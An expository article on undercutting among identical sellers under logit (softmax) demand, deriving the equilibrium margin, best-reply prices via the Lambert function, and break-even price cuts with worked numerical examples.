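# When undercutting pays: price cuts among N identical sellers under logit (softmax) demand

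## Price competition when the cheapest seller does not win every buyer

In price competition, each seller sets a price and buyers decide how much each one sells. A basic question is whether the sellers can all hold a price well above cost, or whether one of them would do better by charging slightly less than the rest, which economists call undercutting. A seller who undercuts earns less on each unit but sells more units, so whether undercutting pays depends on how many buyers the lower price attracts.

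In the simplest market for studying this, N sellers have the same constant unit cost c and initially charge the same price p, so each earns a margin m = p − c on every unit. One seller then changes its price to p − d while the others keep theirs at p. Here d is the price cut, and a negative d is a price rise. Every buyer buys exactly one unit from one of the sellers, so total sales never change. A seller's win probability s is the chance that a buyer picks it, which is also its expected market share. Its expected profit per buyer is s times its margin.

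### Bertrand's argument

The classic argument about undercutting comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In 1883 he reviewed Augustin Cournot's 1838 book, in which Cournot imagined two owners of mineral springs selling identical water. Bertrand objected that at any common price, either owner could undercut the other and "attract all the buyers and thus double his revenue" (English translation accompanying Magnan de Bornier 1992, *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*).

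Suppose two sellers have a unit cost of 10, both charge 14, and split 100 buyers equally. Each sells 50 units at a margin of 4 and earns 200. If every buyer takes the lowest price, a seller that cuts its price to 13.90 sells 100 units at a margin of 3.90 and earns 390. The rival then sells nothing, but can earn 380 by charging 13.80. The first seller now has the same reason to undercut, so the price keeps falling.

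With N sellers, undercutting raises a seller's share from 1/N to 1, so the cut pays whenever m − d is greater than m/N. However small the margin, some cut is small enough to satisfy this. Only when price equals cost does the incentive disappear: a lower price then means a loss on every unit, and a higher price means no sales. (If prices must be whole cents, two sellers can also come to rest a cent or two above cost.)

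Bertrand wrote that the price would fall without limit, not that it would fall to cost, and he took this as a reason why the two owners would rather join forces. Magnan de Bornier traces the modern version, in which price falls to cost, to later economists. Irving Fisher suggested in 1898 that sellers who take each other's prices as fixed would undersell one another until no profit remained, and Edward Chamberlin and Harold Hotelling took up the idea in 1929. Bertrand also misread Cournot, whose model does not allow two prices for the same water.

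The modern textbook model still carries Bertrand's name. In the lecture slides *Static Competition*, Ellison calls it an "exemplifying theory", one that uses extreme assumptions to isolate a force. It assumes that the goods are identical, that each seller can serve the whole market at constant cost, and that the sellers compete only once. The assumption of identical goods matters most in the example above, because it lets a ten-cent price difference move fifty buyers.

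### The logit rule

In most markets a slightly cheaper seller gains some buyers and leaves others where they are. The logit rule is a standard way to describe this. It gives each seller a weight, exp(−price/μ), and sets the win probability equal to the seller's weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

sᵢ = exp(−pᵢ/μ) / [exp(−p₁/μ) + … + exp(−p_N/μ)]

The logit scale μ is measured in money, like the prices. The larger μ is, the less buyers respond to price.

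Suppose three sellers charge 13, 14 and 15, and μ is 2. Adding the same amount to every price multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged, so we can subtract 14 from each price. The weights are exp(0.5) = 1.649, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607, which add up to 3.255. Dividing each weight by this sum gives win probabilities of 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, so the cheapest seller gets about half the buyers and the most expensive still gets almost a fifth.

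The formula is the softmax function used in machine learning, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Here the score is minus the price, and μ is the temperature. The function is older than both uses, and Wikipedia's *Luce's choice axiom* traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics.

As a theory of choice, the rule goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an axiom about probabilities. The economist Daniel McFadden made it a tool for analysing choices among distinct options, starting with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Its use in the theory of oligopoly (markets with few sellers) owes much to *Interpretations of the logit discrete choice models* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1992). Anderson and de Palma (1992) defended the rule as flexible, tractable and intuitively sound for such markets in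 *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation*.

### What the scale does

The table below shows the win probabilities of the same three sellers for several values of μ.

| Logit scale μ | Seller at 13 | Seller at 14 | Seller at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 33.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |

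As μ approaches zero, the cheapest seller gets every buyer, as in Bertrand's case. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, shows that if several options are equally good and better than the rest, they split the choices equally in this limit, just as Bertrand's two owners split the buyers when they charge the same price. As μ grows without bound, price stops mattering and each of the N sellers gets 1/N of the buyers.

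For values of μ in between, a price advantage of μ multiplies the odds that a buyer chooses a seller over a rival by e, about 2.72, and an advantage of about 0.69μ doubles them. The effect of cutting the price by one unit of money therefore depends on μ, and is very large when μ is 0.1 but barely noticeable to buyers when μ is 100.

Bierlaire and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) use μ for the reciprocal of this scale, so a large μ there means that buyers are very sensitive to price. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Position* (2026) use μ as in the formula above. *Position* sets μ to 0.25 by default in its experiments with AI pricing agents.

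### Differing tastes or a noisy buyer

There are two common explanations of why some buyers pay more than they have to. The more usual one is that buyers have different tastes. Each buyer values an offer at v, which is the same for every seller, minus the price, plus a personal taste term for that seller, which might reflect a convenient location or a familiar brand. The buyer knows these terms and chooses the offer with the highest total value. The sellers know only the distribution of tastes in the population. "Identical sellers" then means sellers with equal costs and equal average appeal, though any single buyer may prefer one of them.

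The logit rule follows if the taste terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale μ. A draw from this distribution is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/μ)). Its density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and its standard deviation is about 1.28μ. When μ is 2, a typical difference in taste is worth two or three units of money.

In Bierlaire's notes, the logit rule for two sellers comes from the difference between the buyer's taste terms. The buyer chooses seller 1 when seller 1's taste term exceeds seller 2's by more than p₁ − p₂. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws of the same scale follows the logistic distribution, so seller 1 wins the buyer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(p₂ − p₁)/μ)).

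The derivation extends to more than two sellers because the highest of several independent Gumbel draws with the same scale is also a Gumbel draw with that scale, only shifted. All of a seller's rivals therefore act like one rival with the price −μ ln Σ exp(−pⱼ/μ), where the sum runs over the rivals, and the two-seller formula applies again. In the example, the sellers at 14 and 15 together draw as many buyers as a single seller at 13.05 would, so a price of 13 wins 50.6% of buyers, as before.

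Logit models use the Gumbel distribution for buyers' tastes largely because it is convenient. According to *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter, the Gumbel closely approximates the normal distribution and gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities, while normal taste terms make the model hard to work with. Other taste distributions can give different market shares and a different incentive to undercut.

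The other explanation needs only one buyer and no differences in taste. The goods are identical and the buyer wants the cheapest, but makes mistakes, such as misreading an offer or not checking them all. The win probability is then the share of many purchases in which this buyer would pick a given seller. In one version of this idea, the buyer must pay to learn about the options. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a result of Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which such a buyer chooses by a logit rule whose scale is the cost of one unit of information. If the buyer has no prior leaning towards any seller, the formula is exactly the one above.

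A seller who cares about expected profit can ignore the distinction, because both explanations give the same win probabilities. It matters a good deal for judging the buyers' welfare. A buyer with a strong taste for the seller charging 15 may be right to pay two units more than the lowest price, but a buyer who chooses that seller by mistake has lost the two units.

### Constant odds

Dividing one win probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

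sᵢ/sⱼ = exp((pⱼ − pᵢ)/μ)

so the odds between two sellers depend on their own two prices and on nothing else in the market. In the example, the seller at 13 is 1.65 times as likely to win as the seller at 14. If the seller at 15 closes, the remaining two have 62.2% and 37.8%, and the ratio is still 1.65. Seen the other way round, a new seller at 15 takes 18.6% of each existing seller's buyers.

This property is close to the assumption from which Luce began. His choice axiom says that if a smaller menu lies inside a full menu, the probability of choosing one of the smaller menu's options from the full menu equals the probability that the choice from the full menu falls in the smaller menu, times the probability of choosing that option from the smaller menu alone. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this axiom is equivalent to constant odds. Luce's theorem adds that if the axiom holds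 and every option has a positive chance in every pairwise choice, the probabilities must have the exponential form, with some number attached to each option. The theorem does not determine those numbers. Setting them equal to −price/μ is a further assumption, which makes the rule a theory of demand.

Constant odds can be badly wrong when some options are more alike than others. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example. Travellers choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, and the logit rule gives each a share of one half. If some of the buses are painted red and the others blue, and the two colours are treated as separate options, the rule gives the car only one third. One would expect the car to keep its half, since nobody who preferred driving has any reason to switch, and the two kinds of bus to share the rest.

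For N identical sellers the problem is milder, since no two of them are closer substitutes than any other two. But it still matters what counts as a seller. If one of three sellers charging the same price opened a second shop under another name, with the same goods and price, the rule would raise its total share from one third to one half. Applied work often loosens the assumption for reasons like this. For instance, *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) tests a variant in which shipping services compete more closely with each other than with the alternative of not using them.

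### Nash equilibrium

The usual test of whether a set of prices can last is whether it forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller can raise its own profit by changing its price while the others keep theirs. Prices can pass this test even if all the sellers would earn more by raising their prices together. An equilibrium in which every seller charges the same price is called symmetric. Because the sellers are identical, checking whether a common price is an equilibrium only requires checking whether one seller could earn more at any other price while the rest keep theirs.

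In Bertrand's market with unrestricted prices, the only equilibrium for two sellers is a price equal to cost. Under the logit rule, that price is not an equilibrium. In the earlier example of two sellers with a unit cost of 10 and 100 buyers, suppose μ is 2. If both charge 10, neither earns anything, but a seller who moves up to 11 while the other stays at 10 keeps 37.8 buyers on average and earns 37.8.

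A common price of 14 is an equilibrium, and each seller earns 200 at that price. The ten-cent cut that brought in 390 in Bertrand's market raises the expected number of buyers here only from 50 to 51.2, so profit falls to 199.9. A cut to 13 earns 186.7, and a rise to 15 earns 188.8. The equilibrium margin is therefore well above zero, and under the logit rule it is proportional to μ.

Whether undercutting pays also depends on the number of sellers. Two sellers could hold a price of 14, since neither would gain by undercutting it. With a third seller in the same market, each earns 133.3 at that price, but one who cuts to 13 alone wins 45.2 buyers and earns 135.6.

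## Which way a small price change pays

A common price of 14 held for two sellers but not for three. The difference comes from a threshold margin that depends only on the logit scale and the number of sellers. A seller gains by cutting its price slightly if the common margin is above this threshold, and by raising it slightly if the margin is below.

### Sales after a price change

Suppose N sellers charge p and one of them, the deviator, moves to p − d. Subtracting p from every price leaves the shares unchanged, so the deviator has the weight e^(d/μ) and each of the N − 1 rivals has the weight 1. The deviator's win probability is therefore

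s(d) = e^(d/μ) / [e^(d/μ) + N − 1] = 1 / [1 + (N − 1)e^(−d/μ)]

With d = 0 this is 1/N.

Dividing the new win probability by the old one gives the share ratio, the factor by which the deviator's expected sales grow or shrink:

Φ(d) = N·s(d) = N / [1 + (N − 1)e^(−d/μ)]

With five sellers and μ = 1, a price cut of 0.10 raises sales by 8.2% for the seller that cuts, a cut of 1 about doubles them (Φ = 2.02), and a cut of 3 multiplies them by 4.17.

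Φ is always less than both N and e^(d/μ). It stays below N because a seller who starts with one buyer in N cannot win more than all of them. It stays below e^(d/μ) because a cut multiplies the deviator's odds against each rival by exactly that factor, but the deviator's share grows by less, since it already had some of the buyers. For small cuts, e^(d/μ) is the tighter limit. In the example, it is 1.105 for a cut of 0.10, and the actual ratio is 1.082. For a cut of 3, e^(d/μ) is about 20, so the limit of five is tighter.

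### The profit ratio and its slope

The deviator earned m on each unit before the change and earns m − d afterwards. The profit ratio compares its expected profit after the change with its profit before:

G(d) = (m − d)·s(d) / (m/N) = (1 − d/m)·Φ(d)

A change pays when G is above 1. The first factor falls linearly as the cut grows, reaching zero when the cut equals the margin, while the second factor rises. The slope of G at d = 0 shows which effect is larger for a small cut.

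Differentiating s(d) gives

s′(d) = s(1 − s)/μ

so a price cut wins buyers fastest for a seller who has half the market and slowly for one who has almost none or almost all of it. At the common price s is 1/N, and the slope of the share ratio is N·s′(0) = (N − 1)/(Nμ). The product rule then gives

G′(0) = (N − 1)/(Nμ) − 1/m

The first term is the proportional gain in sales from a small cut, per unit of money, and the second is the proportional loss of margin. They are equal when m has the value

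m* = μN/(N − 1)

The slope is 1/m* − 1/m. It is positive when m is above m*, so a small price cut pays. Below m* it is negative, so a small cut loses money and a small rise pays. At m = m*, the equilibrium margin, neither change pays.

For two sellers and μ = 2, the formula gives m* = 4, so the equilibrium price is 14 when the unit cost is 10. A third seller lowers m* to 3, so a small cut from 14 then pays. An increase in unit cost raises the equilibrium price by the same amount and leaves the margin unchanged. Adding sellers reduces the margin, from 2μ with two sellers to 1.25μ with five, but it always stays above μ.

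Economists often state this test in terms of price elasticity, here the percentage by which a seller's sales rise when it alone cuts its price by one per cent. At a common price p, the elasticity is p/m*. A small cut pays when the elasticity times the margin as a fraction of the price, m/p, exceeds 1. This product is m/m*, the relative margin R, and a small cut d changes profit by a fraction of about (R − 1)d/m.

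### Five sellers and a thousand buyers

Suppose five sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, compete for 1,000 buyers, and μ = 1. The equilibrium margin is 1.25, so the equilibrium price is 11.25. At any common price each seller has 200 buyers, and a seller that cuts its price by 0.10 takes about 16.5 more from the other four. The table shows this cut at three common prices, and the last column shows a rise of 0.10 for comparison.

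| Common price | Profit per seller | Lost on the 200 buyers it had | Earned on 16.5 new buyers | Profit change, cut of 0.10 | Profit change, rise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.50 | 500 | 20 | 39.6 | +3.9% | −4.1% |
| 11.25 | 250 | 20 | 19.0 | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| 10.80 | 160 | 20 | 11.5 | −5.3% | +3.8% |

At every common price, the cut costs the seller 20, because the seller gives up 0.10 on each of the 200 buyers it would have had anyway. The number of new buyers is also the same, since shares depend only on price differences, so whether the cut pays depends on the margin on those buyers. After the cut, that margin is 2.40 each at a common price of 12.50, which more than covers the loss, but only 0.70 at 10.80, which does not.

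A price rise has the opposite effects. The seller collects 0.10 more from each of the roughly 184 buyers who stay and loses the full old margin on the roughly 16 who leave. When the margin is only 0.80, the seller gains 18.4 from the higher price and loses 12.4 from the departing buyers, so the rise increases profit.

Each of the five sellers earns twice as much when they all charge 12.50 as when they all charge 11.25, but any one of them would earn still more by cutting its price from 12.50 while the others held theirs.

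At the equilibrium price, cutting or raising the price by 0.10 lowers profit by about 0.4%. The slope of G is zero there, so a small change of d in either direction lowers profit by a fraction of about d²/(2μm*). A one-cent change lowers it by only 0.004%, so a seller slightly off the equilibrium price has little to gain from finding the exact price.

### Why small changes settle the matter

The slope at d = 0 covers only tiny price changes. But under the logit rule, a seller that loses from a small cut also loses from a large one, because its profit has only one peak.

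Let the deviator charge x while its rivals' prices stay fixed, and let s be its win probability at x. The slope of its profit with respect to its own price is

s·[1 − (x − c)(1 − s)/μ]

The sign depends on the bracket alone. At x = c the bracket equals 1, so profit is rising. As x increases, the margin x − c grows, and so does 1 − s, the share of buyers who go elsewhere. Their product grows steadily from zero without limit, and passes μ exactly once. Profit rises up to that price and falls at every price beyond it. The best reply is the one price that satisfies

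(x − c)(1 − s) = μ

At the common price the left side is m(N − 1)/N, which is above μ exactly when m is above m*. The peak is then at a lower price, so any price rise lowers profit, and a cut raises profit if it is not too large. If m is below m*, the peak is at a higher price, and any cut lowers profit. If m = m*, the seller is already at the peak. In the example with the rivals at 11.25, a seller earns 250 by matching them, 173 by charging 10.50 and 190 by charging 12.25.

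Profit has at most one peak, because its curve bends downwards wherever its slope is zero. Every such point is therefore a peak, and two peaks would need a trough between them. Morrow and Skerlos (2010) use this property in *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand*, and their argument also covers buyers whose utility does not fall linearly with price and sellers with several products. The property is weaker than the usual textbook condition that profit curves downwards everywhere, which fails here because profit flattens out towards zero at very high prices.

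### Why the sellers cannot settle at different prices

Only one common price can be an equilibrium, but the reasoning so far doesn't rule out equilibria in which identical sellers charge different prices, some selling more at a low price and others selling less at a high one.

In any equilibrium, every seller must satisfy its best-reply condition (pᵢ − c)(1 − sᵢ) = μ, where pᵢ − c is its margin and 1 − sᵢ is the share of buyers who choose other sellers. If two sellers charge different prices, the higher-priced one has a larger margin, because their costs are the same, and a larger share of buyers choose its rivals. The left-hand side is therefore larger for that seller, so the condition cannot hold for both, and at least one of them would gain by changing its price.

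Take the two sellers with a unit cost of 10 and μ = 2 again, and suppose they charge 13 and 15. The cheaper seller wins 73.1% of the buyers. Its margin times the share of buyers it doesn't win is 3 × 0.269 = 0.81, which is below μ, so it should raise its price. For the more expensive seller, the product is 5 × 0.731 = 3.66, which is above μ, so it should cut its price. Both gain by moving towards the equilibrium price of 14.

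Perloff and Salop (1985), in *Equilibrium with Product Differentiation*, studied the same market for a general distribution of tastes. They found that at most one common price can be an equilibrium, and their formula for it gives m* when tastes follow the Gumbel distribution. They could rule out unequal prices only for two sellers. With more sellers, a buyer's taste for seller 1 enters every comparison between seller 1 and a rival, so the comparisons are not independent and the algebra of the two-seller proof no longer works. The logit rule avoids this problem because the response to a price change depends directly on the seller's share.

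The best-reply condition also applies when sellers' costs differ. *On Price Equilibrium with Multi-Product Firms* (Sándor, 2004) gives it as a rule for margins, in which a seller's margin equals μ divided by one minus its share. A low-cost seller charges less than its rivals, wins more buyers and earns a larger margin on each. Equivalently, μ divided by a seller's margin equals one minus its share, which can be summed over all sellers. *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects* (Maldonado, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2020) takes this step for sellers without costs in a market where buyers may leave. When every buyer buys, the shares add up to one and the sum is N − 1. The average of 1/margin across sellers is then exactly 1/m*, so cost differences spread the margins around m* without changing this average.

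Morrow and Skerlos note that if no buyer can leave the market, infinite prices for all sellers are always an equilibrium. When every rival charges an infinite price, a seller with any finite price wins all the buyers and earns more the higher that price is, so no finite price is best. This happens because the model assumes buyers will pay any price. Morrow and Skerlos call it an "unacceptable property for realistic market models" that market shares stay the same however high all prices rise together, although *On the existence of a unique price equilibrium* (Mizuno, 2003) uses this property to prove uniqueness. Any upper limit on prices removes the infinite-price equilibrium, because a seller gains by cutting its price when all sellers charge the same price above c + m*. Among finite prices, p = c + m* is the only equilibrium.

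### Other sellers and other buyers

The proof is short when sellers are identical, but proving that an equilibrium exists for unequal sellers takes more work. Economists most often cite the result in *Aggregation and Imperfect Competition* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1991). The paper gives general conditions under which an equilibrium exists for any number of firms selling any set of products, and further conditions under which it is unique. Caplin and Nalebuff show that each seller's profit has a single peak when the distribution of buyers' tastes is regular enough. A common form of this condition is that the logarithm of the taste density is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. *Oligopolistic Competition and the Optimal Provision of Products* (de Palma, Anderson and Nesterov 1995) builds on this condition. The logarithm of the Gumbel density is −x/μ − e^(−x/μ) plus a constant, which is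 concave, so the logit rule qualifies.

A newer proof works differently. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, combine all the prices into one number that goes up whenever a single seller changes its price in a way that raises its own profit. For sellers with one product each, the number under the logit rule is, up to a constant factor,

W = [(p₁ − c₁)e^(−p₁/μ) × … × (p_N − c_N)e^(−p_N/μ)] / [e^(−p₁/μ) + … + e^(−p_N/μ)]

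Each seller's profit is W divided by a factor that does not involve that seller's price. At the prices that maximize W, no seller can raise its profit by changing only its own price, so these prices are an equilibrium. The logarithm of W is strictly concave in the prices, so there is only one finite equilibrium, even if the sellers' costs differ. If sellers change prices one at a time, and only when doing so raises their own profit, W rises at every step, so the sellers never return to an earlier set of prices. With N identical sellers at a common margin m, W is proportional to m^N·e^(−(N−1)m/μ), which is largest at m = m*.

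Sellers with several products are harder to analyze, because their profit need not have the regular shape that Caplin and Nalebuff use. Sándor proved that the logit market still has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the products' costs and appeal, as long as a higher price reduces a product's share and buyers can choose not to buy. Morrow and Skerlos also let buyers choose not to buy, but allow more general responses to price. They prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. Nocke and Schutz prove that an equilibrium also exists in markets with price caps and floors, where older methods can fail.

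Some markets have no equilibrium in which all sellers charge the same price. Perloff and Salop describe one in which many buyers see the brands as identical while others prefer a particular brand. At any common price above cost, a seller can undercut by a cent and win all the indifferent buyers, as in Bertrand's market. At a price equal to cost, a seller does better by raising its price and selling to the buyers who prefer its brand. This problem doesn't arise under logit demand because tastes vary smoothly, so a tiny cut wins only a tiny number of buyers.

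How buyers perceive price also matters. Morrow and Skerlos consider buyers whose utility falls with the logarithm of the price, as α log p, so a given percentage rise always lowers utility by the same amount. If α is 1 or less, sales fall too slowly as the price rises for any finite price to maximize a seller's profit.

A seller may also face two tempting prices when a market mixes groups of buyers whose logit rules have different scales, a low one that attracts the price-sensitive group and a high one that loses it. For sellers with one product each, *Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand Functions* rules out this problem and shows that an equilibrium exists if each seller would win less than half of every group when charging a certain high price that it would never sensibly exceed. A somewhat stronger version of the condition makes the equilibrium unique.

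These results all assume a fixed set of sellers. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* notes that a unique equilibrium in prices does not imply a unique market structure once firms can enter or drop services. In the simplest market, m* depends on N, so each number of sellers has its own equilibrium price.

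## How large a price cut pays

When the common margin m is above the equilibrium margin m*, a small price cut raises a seller's profit. A very large cut lowers it, because a seller that gives up its whole margin earns nothing however many buyers it wins. The table shows the effect of cuts between these extremes for the market with five sellers, 1,000 buyers, a unit cost of 10 and μ = 1. The other four sellers stay at 12.50, a margin of 2m*.

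| Deviator's price | Price cut d | Buyers won | Profit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.50 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| 12.00 | 0.50 | 292 | 584 | +17% |
| 11.61 | 0.89 | 378 | 609 | +22% |
| 11.25 | 1.25 | 466 | 582 | +16% |
| 10.91 | 1.59 | 551 | 501 | about 0 |
| 10.50 | 2.00 | 649 | 324 | −35% |

The best reply is a price of about 11.61. Any cut smaller than about 1.59 pays, including a cut to the equilibrium price of 11.25. The best reply and the break-even cut both have exact formulas.

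### The best reply

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) expresses the best-reply condition as a price, c + μ/(1 − s). This does not yet give a number, because the win probability s depends on the price.

It helps to work with the odds that a buyer chooses the deviator, w = s/(1 − s). Since 1/(1 − s) equals 1 + w, the best margin is μ(1 + w). The logit weights after a price cut d give the same odds as

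w = e^(d/μ)/(N − 1)

The cut is the old margin minus the new one, d = m − μ(1 + w). Putting this into the formula for the odds and moving all the terms in w to the left gives

w·e^w = e^(m/μ − 1)/(N − 1)

The right-hand side contains only known quantities, and the Lambert function W solves equations of this form. For any x ≥ 0, W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. For example, W(0) = 0, and W(e) = 1 because 1·e¹ = e. Maldonado and colleagues note that, for positive x, W(x) increases at a decreasing rate. W can't be written in terms of ordinary powers, exponentials and logarithms, but most mathematical software includes it.

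The best reply is therefore the price at which the seller's margin is

μ(1 + W), with W = W(e^(m/μ − 1)/(N − 1))

The seller's win probability at this price is W/(1 + W). Multiplying it by the margin gives an expected profit of μW per buyer in the market, compared with m/N before the change. If m equals m*, then W is 1/(N − 1) and the margin at this price is also m*.

*A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* credits Li and Huh (2011) with using a formula like this one to find the best prices for a firm with several products, under both the logit rule and its nested variant. *Stable allocations for choice-based collaborative price setting* (2021) derives a version for competing transport operators whose costs and appeal may differ and whose customers may choose none of them. Its formula reduces to the one above when the operators are identical, the rivals all charge the same price,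 and every customer must choose an operator.

At a common price of 12.50, the margin is 2.5. The argument of the Lambert function is e^1.5/4 = 1.120 and the function's value is 0.609, so the best margin is 1.609 and the best price is 11.61. Cutting to that price raises the seller's win probability from 20% to 38% and its profit from 500 to 609.

At a common price of 10.80, the margin is 0.80, which is below m*. The argument of W is e^(−0.2)/4 = 0.205 and W is 0.172, so the best price is 11.17. Raising its price by 0.37 lowers the seller's win probability to 14.7% but increases its profit from 160 to 172.

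For a seller that wants to avoid the Lambert function, the equations also work backwards. Choosing a cut d first, one can compute the common margin at which that cut is the best reply:

m = d + μ + μe^(d/μ)/(N − 1)

With five sellers and μ = 1, a cut of 1 is best when the common margin is 1 + 1 + 2.718/4 = 2.68. The last term is the profit per buyer, so the profit at the best reply equals m − μ − d for any number of sellers. This is more than μ below the m per buyer that a seller would earn if it could win every buyer at the old price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* uses the relation between the margin and the best cut, for two sellers, to limit how much undercutting can earn.

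### How the best reply follows the common price

Taking logarithms of the equation for w gives w + ln w = m/μ − 1 − ln(N − 1). Differentiating with respect to m shows that the best margin, μ(1 + w), changes at the rate w/(1 + w), which is the deviator's win probability s. If the other sellers raise their prices by 0.10, a seller whose best reply wins 38% of the buyers should raise its own by about 0.038.

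| Common price | Best reply | Win probability at the best reply | Profit at the common price | Profit at the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.80 | 11.17 | 14.7% | 160 | 172 |
| 11.25 | 11.25 | 20.0% | 250 | 250 |
| 12.50 | 11.61 | 37.9% | 500 | 609 |
| 15.00 | 12.95 | 66.1% | 1,000 | 1,947 |
| 20.00 | 16.85 | 85.4% | 2,000 | 5,848 |

Because the rate is always between 0 and 1, the best reply lies between the common price and the equilibrium price. A seller facing rivals at 12.50 undercuts them but stays well above the equilibrium price of 11.25, because charging more than that price is also more profitable for the seller when its rivals do so. Repeated best replies therefore approach the equilibrium price step by step.

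The best reply is always above c + μ, because W is always positive. If the four rivals all sold at cost, a seller would still do best by charging 11.08, winning 7.8% of the buyers and earning 84.5.

At high common prices, the win probability approaches one and the best reply rises almost one for one with the common price. The best cut is exactly μ·ln((N − 1)W), so it grows only with the logarithm of W. It is 3.15 at a common price of 20 and 5.92 at 110, which is ten times as far above cost. At 110, the best cut already wins nearly 99% of the buyers, so a deeper cut would attract almost nobody else and would reduce what the seller earns on the buyers it has.

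### The break-even cut

A price cut pays when the profit ratio G(d) is above 1, that is, when

(1 − d/m)·N / [1 + (N − 1)e^(−d/μ)] > 1

Multiplying by the denominator and collecting terms turns this into (N − 1)(1 − e^(−d/μ)) > N·d/m. Dividing by N − 1 leaves N/((N − 1)m) as the coefficient of d, which equals 1/(μR), where R = m/m* is the relative margin. A cut therefore pays exactly when

1 − e^(−d/μ) > d/(μR)

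As d grows, the left-hand side rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1, while the right-hand side rises in a straight line. When R is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line and stays above it until their only crossing, at the break-even cut. When R is 1 or less, the line is above the curve from the start and no cut pays.

The number of sellers affects this condition only through R. With μ = 1, the relative margin R is 2 both for two sellers with a common margin of 4 and for five sellers with a common margin of 2.5. Cuts of up to 1.59 pay in both markets, but the most profitable cut is 0.79 for two sellers and 0.89 for five.

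Writing the break-even cut as μRz turns the condition into an equation for z:

1 − z = e^(−Rz)

Since μR = m(N − 1)/N, the break-even cut is also

m·z·(N − 1)/N

In Bertrand's market, a cut pays as long as the new margin is more than m/N, so the largest cut that pays is m(N − 1)/N. Under the logit rule, the largest cut that pays is a fraction z of that, and z depends only on R. The value of z can be found by starting with z = 1 and repeatedly replacing it with 1 − e^(−Rz) until it stops changing.

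The table gives z for several relative margins, with the corresponding prices and cuts in the market with five sellers.

| Relative margin R | z | Common price | Best cut | Profit gain from the best cut | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11.38 | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 11.88 | 0.47 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 12.50 | 0.89 | 22% | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 13.75 | 1.56 | 59% | 2.82 |

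At three times the equilibrium margin, the range of cuts that pay is already 94% as wide as under Bertrand competition, but the best cut is very different. A Bertrand seller does best with the smallest possible cut, since that wins every customer, whereas a logit seller priced at 13.75, with a margin of 3.75, does best by cutting its price by 1.56.

The logit scale has a less obvious effect on the best cut. The next table keeps the common price at 12.50 and varies μ.

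| Logit scale μ | Equilibrium price | Best cut | Buyers won out of 1,000 | Profit | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.07 | 996 | 2,421 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.13 | 0.44 | 952 | 1,964 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 10.63 | 1.03 | 661 | 974 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 11.25 | 0.89 | 379 | 609 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 12.50 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 0 |

The best cut is small when buyers are very sensitive to price, because a few cents bring in nearly all of them. As μ grows, buyers become less sensitive and it takes a larger cut to win them, so the best cut deepens. Eventually they respond so weakly that extra discounts bring in too few of them, and the best cut shrinks to zero at μ = 2, where 12.50 is the equilibrium price. The profit from undercutting falls steadily as μ rises to 2.

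### Price rises below the equilibrium margin

When R is below 1, the same inequality applies with a negative d. If the seller raises its price by r, so that d = −r, the rise pays exactly when

e^(r/μ) − 1 < r/(μR)

When R = m(N − 1)/N is below 1, the exponential curve starts below the line and crosses it later. A price rise of r = Ry breaks even when 1 + y = e^(Ry). For R = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, y is about 0.23, 0.73 and 2.51.

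At a common price of 10.80, R is 0.64 and y is 1.30, so a seller gains from any price rise of less than about 0.83. The best rise, to 11.17, increases its profit by 7.7%. At 11.63 its profit is back at 160, because it sells to 98 buyers at a margin of 1.63 instead of 200 at 0.80.

A profitable cut can never exceed m(N − 1)/N, but a profitable rise has no such limit. When all sellers charge 10.63, each has a margin of 0.63, half the equilibrium margin, and a seller gains from raising its price by up to 1.26, twice its margin. As the common margin approaches zero, so does profit at the common price, and almost any price rise increases a seller's profit.

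### The gain near equilibrium

A seller gains little from undercutting when the common price is only slightly above the equilibrium price. Close to the equilibrium, the best reply moves 1/N as far as the common price, because the seller's win probability there is 1/N. If the common price is Δ above the equilibrium price, the best reply is therefore about Δ/N above the equilibrium price, and the best cut is about Δ(N − 1)/N.

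When the common price is the equilibrium price, a seller that moves a distance a away from it loses a fraction of about a²/(2μm*) of its profit of m*/N per buyer, which comes to a²/(2Nμ). Profit near the best reply follows almost the same parabola when the common price is a little higher. Setting a = Δ(N − 1)/N gives the gain from moving to the best reply:

(N − 1)²Δ²/(2N³μ)

This is again an amount per buyer in the whole market. With five sellers, 1,000 buyers and μ = 1, it comes to 64Δ².

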